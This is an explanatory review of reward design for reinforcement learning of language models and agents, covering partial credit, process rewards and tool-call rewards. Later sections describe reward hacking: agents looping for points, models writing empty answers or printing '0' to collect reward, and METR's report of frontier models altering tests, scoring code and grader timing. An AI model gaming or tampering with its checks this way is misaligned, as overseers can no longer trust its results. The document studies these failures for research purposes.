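| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

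With one program, the two rewards give nearly equal results in three of the four comparisons. With 16 programs, partial credit is behind by about two points in all four. In the first comparison, partial credit sped up early training, but its lead disappeared. The two rewards also taught the model to solve almost the same problems, with outcomes that agreed on 97% of the 3,521 training problems.

Among groups with any variation in their partial-credit scores, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups scored strictly between 0 and 1. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that the scores poorly measured how close a program was to being correct. A brute-force program can pass many tests with a method that will never pass them all, while a program with the right method and one small mistake can fail most of them. In a group without a complete solution, the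 partly successful programs pull the model in different directions, and their effects largely cancel. This is consistent with the theory of Shang and colleagues, in which partial credit helps if the half-right answer resembles the right one.

Li, Liu and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight. The first model then solved 40.4% of problems with one program per problem and 55.3% with 16, no better than before. This is consistent with the VeRPO result, because their weights didn't correct for the number of easy tests, they gave no separate reward for full success, and the model submitted only one program at a time, the setting in which VeRPO gained little. But they didn't test VeRPO itself, so only the team that developed it has reported evidence of its large gain.

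### Starting with partial credit, then switching

If partial credit helps early and hinders later, a designer could use it only at the start. Li, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of tests it passed during the first 256 of 768 training steps, and after that only for passing all of them. The model solved 40.6% of problems when allowed one program per problem and 57.8% when allowed 16, practically the same as with the all-or-nothing reward throughout. But this model could already learn from the all-or-nothing reward, so it had little need for partial credit at the start.

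In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose problems on which a model learns nothing from the all-or-nothing reward. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct didn't solve any of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

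| Reward | Outcome of training |
|---|---|
| Full success only | No progress |
| Share of tests only | The share rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs complete |
| Share of tests, then full success | Nearly every puzzle solved |

For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were complete. The success rate then rose abruptly to almost 100%. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period with little visible progress. A designer who stopped the run 400 steps after the switch would have concluded that the method didn't work.

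The partial-credit phase needed to produce only a few complete programs. The model wrote 768 programs per step, so even at a rate of one in 10,000, a complete one would appear about every 13 steps. After the switch, only groups with a complete program changed the model, and each success made the next more likely.

On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off. The model never wrote a complete program, so a switch to rewarding only complete programs would have had none to reward. On an easier family, which the model occasionally solved from the start, 100 steps of partial credit made later training faster and steadier. Sun and colleagues saw the same kind of sudden jump with a larger model, Nemotron-14B.

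Training on easier problems first can replace partial credit. The model mastered the original family of puzzles after practising on simple puzzles and then on ones about matching colour patterns. It did not master the family when the second stage used puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as digits of a number. Partial credit is more convenient because the designer doesn't have to find a suitable family of related problems.

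### Planning trips with four rewards

Software can also check finished work other than programs, such as travel plans. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark for language-model agents, a user asks for a trip, and the agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants in a database and writes an itinerary. Software checks the itinerary against commonsense rules, such as not inventing places, and against the user's requirements, such as a budget. The itinerary succeeds only if it passes every check.

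Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on this task with four rewards:

- **Dense:** the share of checks passed in each of the two categories, plus a point for each category passed in full and a point for complete success.
- **By category:** the same points, without the shares.
- **Sparse:** a point for complete success and nothing else.
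- **Staged:** the dense reward at first and the sparse reward by the end.

An itinerary that meets all the user's requirements but follows only 90% of the commonsense rules earns 2.9 out of 5 under the dense reward, 1 out of 3 when scored by category, and 0 under the sparse reward.

Before reinforcement learning, each model learned to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests, with model sizes in billions of parameters:

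| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| By category | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from the staged reward and the largest from the dense one. They also consider the sparse reward insufficient because it never ranked first.

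The differences are too small to support such firm advice. With 1,000 test requests, chance can easily produce a gap of about four points between two equally good models. Separate training runs with the same reward would differ too, but the tables don't report that variation. The only gaps clearly larger than four points are the staged reward's lead over the category reward for the smallest model and the dense reward's lead over the staged reward for the largest. The sparse reward was never more than 3.3 points behind the best.

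Other training choices made more difference. Replacing GRPO with DAPO, a variant that discards groups in which all rewards are equal, raised the smallest model's success with the category reward from 30.1% to 36.9%. The 3B model with the staged reward reached 25.9% success when trained only on the hardest requests and 49.9% when trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests.

The sparse reward probably did well because all three models could already succeed sometimes. If every request were equally difficult, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success 44% of the time for the smallest model and 83% of the time for the largest.

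*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same benchmark, trained larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, without first having them imitate successful attempts. It used the same four types of reward and repeated each training run five times. Before training, the 8B model had a success rate of zero and produced no valid itineraries. All five of its runs collapsed with the sparse reward, and three collapsed with the category reward. With the dense reward, it reached an average success rate of 39.9%.

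The 32B model began at 0.6% and reached at least 42% with every reward. The staged reward gave the highest average, 47%, but the differences between rewards weren't statistically significant.

These results suggest that a model's initial success rate is a better predictor than its size of whether it will learn from a sparse reward. Wu and colleagues' 1.5B model learned well from the sparse reward, while Zhu and colleagues' 8B model learned nothing from it. The imitation stage probably explains the difference, but the two studies also used different models and training data, so this isn't proven.

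With the dense reward and longer training, the 8B model reached 56.4%, almost the same as the 32B model's 56.9%. It got close to that level with less than a third of the computation. Partial credit may therefore make a smaller model good enough for a designer with a limited budget.

### Effects on other tasks

A reward can improve the task it scores and make the model worse at others. Wu and colleagues tested their travel planners on seven sets of factual questions, which the models could answer with the help of a Wikipedia search tool. The table gives the average accuracy:

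| Reward in travel planning | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| By category | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Sparse | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Staged | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

The dense reward, which gave the 7B model its highest success rate in travel planning, left it an average of 5.2 points below its starting score on these questions. The model got worse on all seven sets, although one set, which dropped 16 points, accounts for nearly half of the average decline. Wu and colleagues conclude that very dense rewards make a model too specialised in the format of the training task.

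Density can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse reward also left the 7B model 3.2 points below where it started. Only the category reward, which lies between the other two in density, improved the 7B model. Every reward raised the average for the two smaller models, and the dense reward more than doubled the smallest model's accuracy.

The decline may instead come from how thoroughly a model adapts to travel planning. Among the 7B models, the two with the highest success rates in travel planning had the lowest accuracy on the questions. In a separate experiment with the 3B model and the staged reward, increasing the number of training requests from 1,000 to 2,000 raised travel success by 0.9 points but lowered accuracy on the questions by 2.8 points. But the 3B model that did best in travel planning also did best on the questions, so the pattern isn't consistent.

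Zhu and colleagues found that, after training, their models mostly did as well as or better than before on three other benchmarks of planning, instruction following and tool use. Designers who want a model to keep its other skills therefore have reason to test them directly, whichever reward it trains on.

### Putting paragraphs back in order

In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used partial credit to train models to work with long texts. They removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from a document, shuffled them and asked the model which paragraph belonged in which gap. The original document provides the right order, so no human has to write an answer key.

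An answer that uses each paragraph exactly once earns the fraction of gaps it fills correctly, so a perfect answer earns 1. Any other answer earns 0. Without the requirement to use each paragraph once, a model could name the same paragraph for every gap and be sure of getting one right.

The more paragraphs are missing, the more the partial credit matters. On average, a random order puts exactly one paragraph in the right place, however many there are:

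| Missing paragraphs | Chance that a random order is perfect | Average partial-credit reward for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | 0.125 |

With two paragraphs, an order is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward are identical.

Xiao and colleagues trained two models with each reward and tested them on RULER, a benchmark of other long-text tasks. The two rewards gave similar results with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the all-or-nothing reward was clearly worse with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. The researchers suspect that training became unstable because positive rewards were scarce, but this doesn't explain why the LLaMA model did about as well with either reward.

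The training schedule made it easier for the models to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. They began with two missing paragraphs and moved on to eight only at the end, so they could improve while success was still common. As the task became harder, one model may have kept succeeding often enough to keep learning, while the other didn't. Comparing how often each model found the perfect order at each stage would test this explanation. The RULER scores can't test it because they measure how well the training carried over to other tasks, not how well the models learned to order paragraphs.

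### Does partial credit reduce reward hacking?

Partial credit could plausibly make a model less likely to cheat. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a model that can't solve a problem earns nothing for an honest attempt, so it can only earn reward through a trick. With partial credit, an honest attempt can earn some reward. But partial credit also adds more ways to earn reward, and some of them may be easy to exploit.

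*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found no statistically significant difference in reward hacking between rewarding code for the share of tests it passed and rewarding it only if it passed all of them.

Some developers prefer the all-or-nothing reward because they expect it to prevent tricks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, DeepCoder's developers rewarded only the final outcome, which keeps the model from learning to print memorised answers to public tests. Under this reward, a program that passes three of ten tests by printing memorised answers earns nothing, whereas partial credit would give it 0.3. The protection fails if the model has memorised all ten answers, because the program then earns full marks under either reward.

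Partial credit is riskier when a useless program can also earn it. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B wrote Lua programs. A program scored 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The 0.2 was meant to reward an intermediate step, much like the early rungs of Sijwali and Saha's ladder. During training, the model's total reward from partial credit grew faster than its reward from correct solutions. It often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0". The resulting models solved fewer problems than the comparison model.

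A little arithmetic shows when this trick pays. Printing "0" practically always earns 0.2. Suppose a serious attempt passes every test with probability p and fails to run properly with probability c. In the remaining cases it runs but gives a wrong answer, so its average reward is

p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c) = 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.2c

This is less than 0.2 whenever c is more than four times p. So a model that solves 5% of problems but writes programs that crash or never finish 30% of the time earns more by printing "0" than by trying to solve them. Removing the 0.2 eliminates this incentive, but it also removes the reward for writing programs that run. Rewarding the share of tests passed makes this trick less rewarding, since a program that always prints "0" passes only the tests whose correct answer is 0.

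## Experiments that score each step of a language model's reasoning

If a model writes a ten-line solution with the wrong answer, a score for the finished work penalises all ten lines, including those that were right. A *process reward* scores each step separately, where a step is usually a line or a short paragraph. A failed attempt can still get credit for its good steps, and the model gets information about where it went wrong. Process rewards have worked well for choosing among finished answers but have been harder to use in training, where models have learned to write empty answers or make more and more tool calls.

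The scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a second language model trained on labelled examples to predict whether a step is correct. People can label the steps, but this is expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes later methods that estimate a step's quality by sampling several continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer. LeanPRM gets its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

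### Choosing among finished answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the resulting 9,856 step labels were used to train a *process reward model*. An *outcome reward model* learned only from whether final answers were right. For each test problem, the main model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or one of the reward models selected one.

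All versions in the table began by imitating human solutions. Faulty reasoning means at least one wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right.

| Further training | Selection by | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| None | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| None | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
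| With outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| With process model | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Using the process model to select answers lowered the rate of wrong answers by 8.2 percentage points, and also training with it lowered the rate by only another 1.2. The outcome model did about as well, perhaps because it had learned more than its labels recorded. Its predictions agreed better with the human labels for each step than with the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, since annotators checked only 200 solutions per version and often disagreed.

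The training method also gave the language model little opportunity to inflate its score. At each step, the model wrote 96 candidates, and the software kept the one the process model rated highest. The language model then learned to imitate the resulting solutions, so it never received a sum of step scores that it could raise by writing more steps.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, from the MATH collection, and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions. A solution's score is the product of its steps' estimated probabilities of being correct, so a solution with four steps at 0.95 scores 0.81. The highest-scoring of many solutions was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process model chose correctly 72.9%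 of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison was not entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models of both kinds on identical solutions, which the large process model labeled, and process supervision was still clearly better. But they never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

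### Why training is harder

Using a reward model to choose among finished answers does harm only if one of them happens to score too high because of the model's mistakes. Training on the model's scores makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so a mistake that affects one answer in 10,000 at the start can affect most answers later. In an experiment in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training, while the success rate peaked and then fell.

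DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and decided not to use them. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale. DeepSeek also considers reward hacking inevitable with a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes extra computation. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and it cautions that its setbacks don't prove the approach can't work.

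### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, which encourages a model to write more steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) consider this summing the main cause of reward hacking with process rewards and propose using the lowest step score instead of the sum.

Suppose a scorer gives a flawed four-step solution 0.9 for restating the problem, 0.8 for setting up an equation, 0.3 for a faulty piece of algebra and 0.6 for the answer. The model could add safe steps, such as announcing a plan, that score 0.9 each:

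| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| Flawed, with two safe steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.8 |

Adding two safe steps to the flawed solution raises its sum above the correct one's but doesn't change its minimum. The mean is harder to inflate, since the flawed solution would need 37 safe steps to overtake the correct one. The product falls with every step that scores below 1, so it favours short solutions.

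The choice of rule also affects how much credit each step receives. With a sum and no discounting, a step gets its own score plus all later ones, so the four steps of the flawed solution get 2.6, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.6. Under the minimum rule, every step up to and including the worst gets the worst score, here 0.3, and later steps get 0. Cheng and colleagues approximate this by multiplying each score rᵢ by a weight:

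weightᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

With T set to 0.1, the weighted scores of the flawed solution add up to 0.319, and adding the two safe steps raises the total only to 0.321.

A nine-step solution from a real training run illustrates the difference between the sum and the minimum. The first three steps planned the work, and some later steps contained mistakes, which the scorer rated negatively. Under the sum, the update made the planning steps more likely and the mistaken steps less likely, which teaches a model to plan without solving anything. Under the minimum, all nine steps became less likely, with the largest drop at the first mistake.

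Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a scorer trained on PRM800K. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The combined reward included step scores for every problem but final-answer checks for only a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training | Answer checks only | Minimum step score only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
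| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

With summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and average accuracy fell to about 30% by step 80, well below the starting level. With the minimum score, models reached the same accuracy as with answer checks, using about 30% as many training steps.

The gains in final accuracy are less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the AMC23 benchmark alone accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points by which the combined reward beat answer checks. The table also reports the best saved version of each model, which matters for the runs with step scores alone because all of them eventually ended in reward hacking. A designer would need some problems with known answers to tell when to stop training.

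### Leaving out the risky steps

Taking the minimum removes the benefit of adding safe steps, but a model can still gain by leaving out risky ones. An answer consisting only of "Thank you" and scored 0.9 would beat the correct solution in the example, whose minimum is 0.8. Cheng and colleagues saw models write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. They explain that the scorer reads from left to right and rates a step without knowing whether anything follows. Checking some final answers for correctness helps because answers like "Thank you" always fail the check.

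*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found the same empty or nonsensical answers when training with a scorer that learned from human labels. With a scorer trained without such labels, the hacking began much later, and the model eventually wrote one step and stopped. A third scorer, trained on labels that the unsupervised one generated, eliminated these trivial answers, but the model then put its whole solution into a single long step, leaving no separate steps to score.

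Even the combined reward could fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, Qwen2.5-7B suddenly began writing long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five steps. They tried giving no reward for answers that a program identified as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program didn't detect.

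### Paying for progress

A correct step, such as restating the problem, can leave the model no closer to the answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. They estimate the chance after a given step by letting a model complete the solution several times from that point and counting the right answers.

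Here is a solution to a problem that the completing model solves 30% of the time from the start:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward for the level | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sets up the right equation | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Makes a mistake in the algebra | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | | 1.0 | −0.3 |

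Rewarding the level gives the model 0.3 for restating the problem, and would give it another 0.3 for each further restatement. Setlur and colleagues saw the effect of this incentive in several runs, where the model learned to begin its answers with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never found the better strategy of solving it.

Progress is a potential-based shaping reward, with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting, so the rewards add up to the final chance minus the initial one. The final chance is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Total progress therefore equals the reward for a correct answer minus a constant, the initial chance, and padding the reasoning with extra steps can't raise it.

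Setlur and colleagues, however, credit each step with the eventual outcome and only the progress made in that step. If they also counted later progress, the terms would cancel, and the process reward would only rescale the outcome reward and add a baseline. Crediting each step's progress separately lets progress influence which steps the model learns, but the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy no longer applies automatically.

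The result also depends on which model completes the solutions. If it is the model in training, the average update points in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone. A different model, which Setlur and colleagues call the *prover*, can add information, but not if it succeeds from everywhere or from nowhere. One way to get a moderately strong prover is to give the original model K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability

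1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another. With four attempts, the chances of at least one success are 34% and 76%, so the gap between the steps grows from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts, the chances are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to about three points.

In training experiments with Gemma models of two and nine billion parameters, adding progress rewards improved accuracy on MATH by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone. The smaller model needed only about a sixth as much training to reach the same accuracy. The two-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes, which suggests that a prover needn't be stronger than the model being trained. The training comparison leaves out the computation needed to prepare the scorer, which has to learn from many sampled completions.

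### Scoring an agent's tool calls

For an agent that uses tools such as databases and calculators, a step is usually a tool call or a turn in a conversation. If the designer has a reference list of correct calls, a program can score each call without a learned reward model. *AdaReasoner* (2026), for example, gives each call 0 to 4 points for its structure, tool name, parameter names and parameter contents, and averages the points over all turns with tool calls. These checks are exact, but an agent may still earn credit for calls that don't help.

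In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions with a set of tools and compared several rewards. One reward was the share of the reference solution's tools that the model called, with no penalty for calling extra tools. A model can get the full reward by calling every available tool, although the reference solutions need only 3.15 calls on average. The researchers attribute some failures, including excessive tool calls and attempts that never end, to the design of the reward.

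Their remedy uses two measures. *Recall* is the share of the reference calls that the agent made, and *precision* is the share of the agent's calls that match the reference. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question needs three calls, the measures compare as follows:

| Calls made | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
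| The three needed and 15 others | 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| One of the three needed | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |

One version of their reward also lowers precision for repeated calls, which discourages padding. *ASTRA* (2026) compares recall, precision and F1 in training runs that differed only in the reward, with recall representing task completion and precision representing efficiency. The agent rewarded for recall alone made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. With precision alone, it made too few calls and training collapsed later, while training with F1 remained stable.

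A badly designed penalty for extra tool calls can be as harmful as no penalty. *S1-VL* (2026), which trains a model to answer scientific questions about images, at first gave full marks for tool efficiency to answers that used no tools, and the model stopped using them. The revised reward gave nothing for zero calls, full marks for one and less for each further call, with a separate bonus for using a tool at all. This fixed the problem, but it also favours a single call on questions that need several. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead penalises an agent only when it makes over 50% more calls than the task's reference solution.

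Designers can also withhold reward for repeated actions. The tool bonus in *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) rewards each distinct call only once per attempt, and only if it runs successfully and does more than read information. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), one predicate requires repeated attempts to fix a program and test it again. The language model that judges this can wrongly credit an agent for running the same test several times without fixing anything. A scoring program therefore gives −1 to steps with suspicious patterns, such as consecutive repetition, and 0 to all others, so the agent can't gain reward from this score.

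### Useful-looking turns that don't predict success

An agent may also earn credit for sensible actions that are equally common in successes and failures. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, using simulated airline customers and counting an attempt as a success if the booking database ended up in the right state. They gave each turn a reward of 1 for a call that matched the reference, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for other changes to the database, with small penalties for errors and duplicates.

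They then compared successful and failed attempts. Lookups were equally common in both, so the 0.3 told the model nothing about how to succeed. Changes that didn't match the reference were more common in failures, yet they earned a reward. The recalibrated version gives 0 for lookups and −0.1 for such changes. The table shows success rates on new tasks:

| Reward | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
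| Before training | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Success only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Original turn rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Recalibrated turn rewards | 66.7% | 69.5% |

With the original turn rewards, the larger model scored 14 points lower than with the success-only reward. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of that gap to the runs' different learning rates, which leaves about four points for the rewards themselves. The turn rewards probably did some harm, because both models finished below their starting level, and a lower learning rate could explain a smaller improvement but not so easily a decline.

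The evidence that recalibration beats a plain reward for success is weaker. Each result comes from 200 attempts, four at each of 50 tasks, so recalibration's lead of 1.5 points with the larger model is a difference of three attempts.

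## Observed cases of agents exploiting intermediate rewards

Modecrua and colleagues had to compare successful and failed attempts to discover that their reward for lookups was useless. Other flawed rewards have led to behaviour that is obviously wrong to anyone watching the agent. In the best-known cases, the agent collects the same reward repeatedly, meets the measured condition in a way the designer didn't foresee, or interferes with the scoring program. These cases differ in their remedies and in the role of partial credit.

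### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward during the roughly half of each lap when it was heading towards the goal.

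In a passage Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledge that their reward function favoured this behaviour. Klassen illustrates the remedy with a smaller version, in which every move costs 1 and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back then earn 1 in total, so the agent can keep gaining reward by going back and forth. If each move away also costs an extra 3, the two moves earn −2 in total, the same as they would with no bonus.

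In a similar story, a soccer-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which credits the story to Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper, says the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly, briefly losing contact so that it could touch the ball again. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the same behaviour as something that might happen, with potential-based shaping as the cure. Writers usually tell this story in a sentence, without the size of the reward or any results, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

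The most famous case of an agent looping to collect rewards comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

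The agent's 20% lead is in points, which it trained to collect. People who were trying to win the race had less reason to collect them, so the comparison is little evidence of who was better at the game.

OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations, having people rate the agent's behaviour, and training on many similar games so that the agent could infer their usual goal. It didn't report trying any of them on CoastRunners. The agent was rewarded only for points, with no separate reward for finishing, although *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward.

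An agent can also collect reward repeatedly by doing nothing. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes solutions to a contest in which a simulated human skeleton had to walk at a given velocity. The original penalty for not moving was so small that agents learned to stand still. One team multiplied the penalty by eight, up to a maximum of 12, so that standing still earned slightly less than zero, while moving at the right velocity earned 10, as before.

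The team also tried extra positive rewards to make the walk more natural, but the agent pursued them at the expense of walking well. The team therefore added only penalties, such as those for straight knees and crossed legs. An agent that walked well could avoid these penalties, but no posture could earn it more than the 10 it got for walking correctly.

### Meeting the condition by another route

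Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Their final set of rewards had these parts, which the agent could receive at every step:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
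| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Lifted brick approaching the second one | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The condition for the 0.25 reward is meant to detect a grasp. Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. But while designing the reward, they measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues say was on the bottom face. The agent learned to raise the bottom face by flipping the brick over, which is much easier than lifting it.

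Measuring the height of the brick's centre would have closed this loophole, because flipping a brick barely changes that height. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of the finished stack: the brick's top face must also be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. They note that a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

Popov and colleagues had two other problems with the same task. In one, the agent learned a grasp that earned the intermediate reward but was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Under the final weights, stacking would have earned more in the long run, since a finished stack earns 1 per step and holding the brick earns at most 0.5. But an agent that has never completed a stack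 experiences only the loss of the grasping reward when it lets go.

Popov and colleagues also tested rewarding only the finished stack, training ten agents with each version of the reward. Agents that started with both bricks on the table learned nothing from the stacking reward alone. When grasping was also rewarded, they slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made this faster, but they still didn't get beyond grasping. They learned to stack only with the full set of rewards.

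Popov and colleagues also tested a different remedy, which made partial credit unnecessary. They started each episode at a random point along a successful attempt by an agent they had already trained, so some episodes began with the stack almost finished. All the new agents then learned the task from the stacking reward alone, within a million steps. This method needs a person or a trained agent to supply successful attempts, but it leaves no intermediate reward to exploit. Their trained policy for the full task succeeded 95.5% of the time across 1,000 random starting positions.

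Another robot arm had to slide a block to a target position on a table. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, cites a 2018 bug report by a user named Chopra that describes how the arm moved the table itself. The designers wanted the arm to push the block, but the reward depends only on where the block ends up. The Farama Foundation's *Push* documents current versions of the simulation, in which the default reward is 0 if the block is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. A designer can instead choose a dense reward equal to minus the distance between the block and the target.

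Both rewards score a block the same whether the arm pushed it or the table carried it. The 25 numbers the agent receives about the arm and the block don't include the table's position either, so the agent could learn to move the table without any information about where it was. The list doesn't include a fix. A designer could fasten the simulated table to the floor or add a condition that the table must not move.

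An unexpected solution can be a good one. If the robot's owner only wanted the block in a certain part of the room, moving the table would work well. Krakovna and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and was important in its match against Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to separate such solutions from undesirable ones. The designer has to decide, often only after seeing what the agent does.

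### Acting on the grader

Unlike the arm that moved the table, some systems change the materials that determine their score. In a 2013 case from the list, GenProg, a tool that repairs computer programs by trial and error, had to make a program's output match a file containing the correct output. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing, which the comparison accepted as a match.

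Krakovna and colleagues call it *reward tampering* when an agent interferes with its own reward in this way. They explain that designers usually assume the agent can't affect how its task is specified. That assumption holds in a sealed simulation, but any reward function used outside one is stored on a physical computer. A language model that writes and runs software may have access to the files used to score it.

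METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports many cases of models exploiting their rewards. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, gave models tasks in software development and AI research. The goal was to solve each task as instructed, and the reward was the score from an automatic grader. Several models, from more than one developer, altered the tests or the scoring code, or found the answer that the grader was using for comparison. When asked to write a fast program, OpenAI's o3 wrote one that returned the grader's precomputed answer and prevented the grader from timing the work properly.

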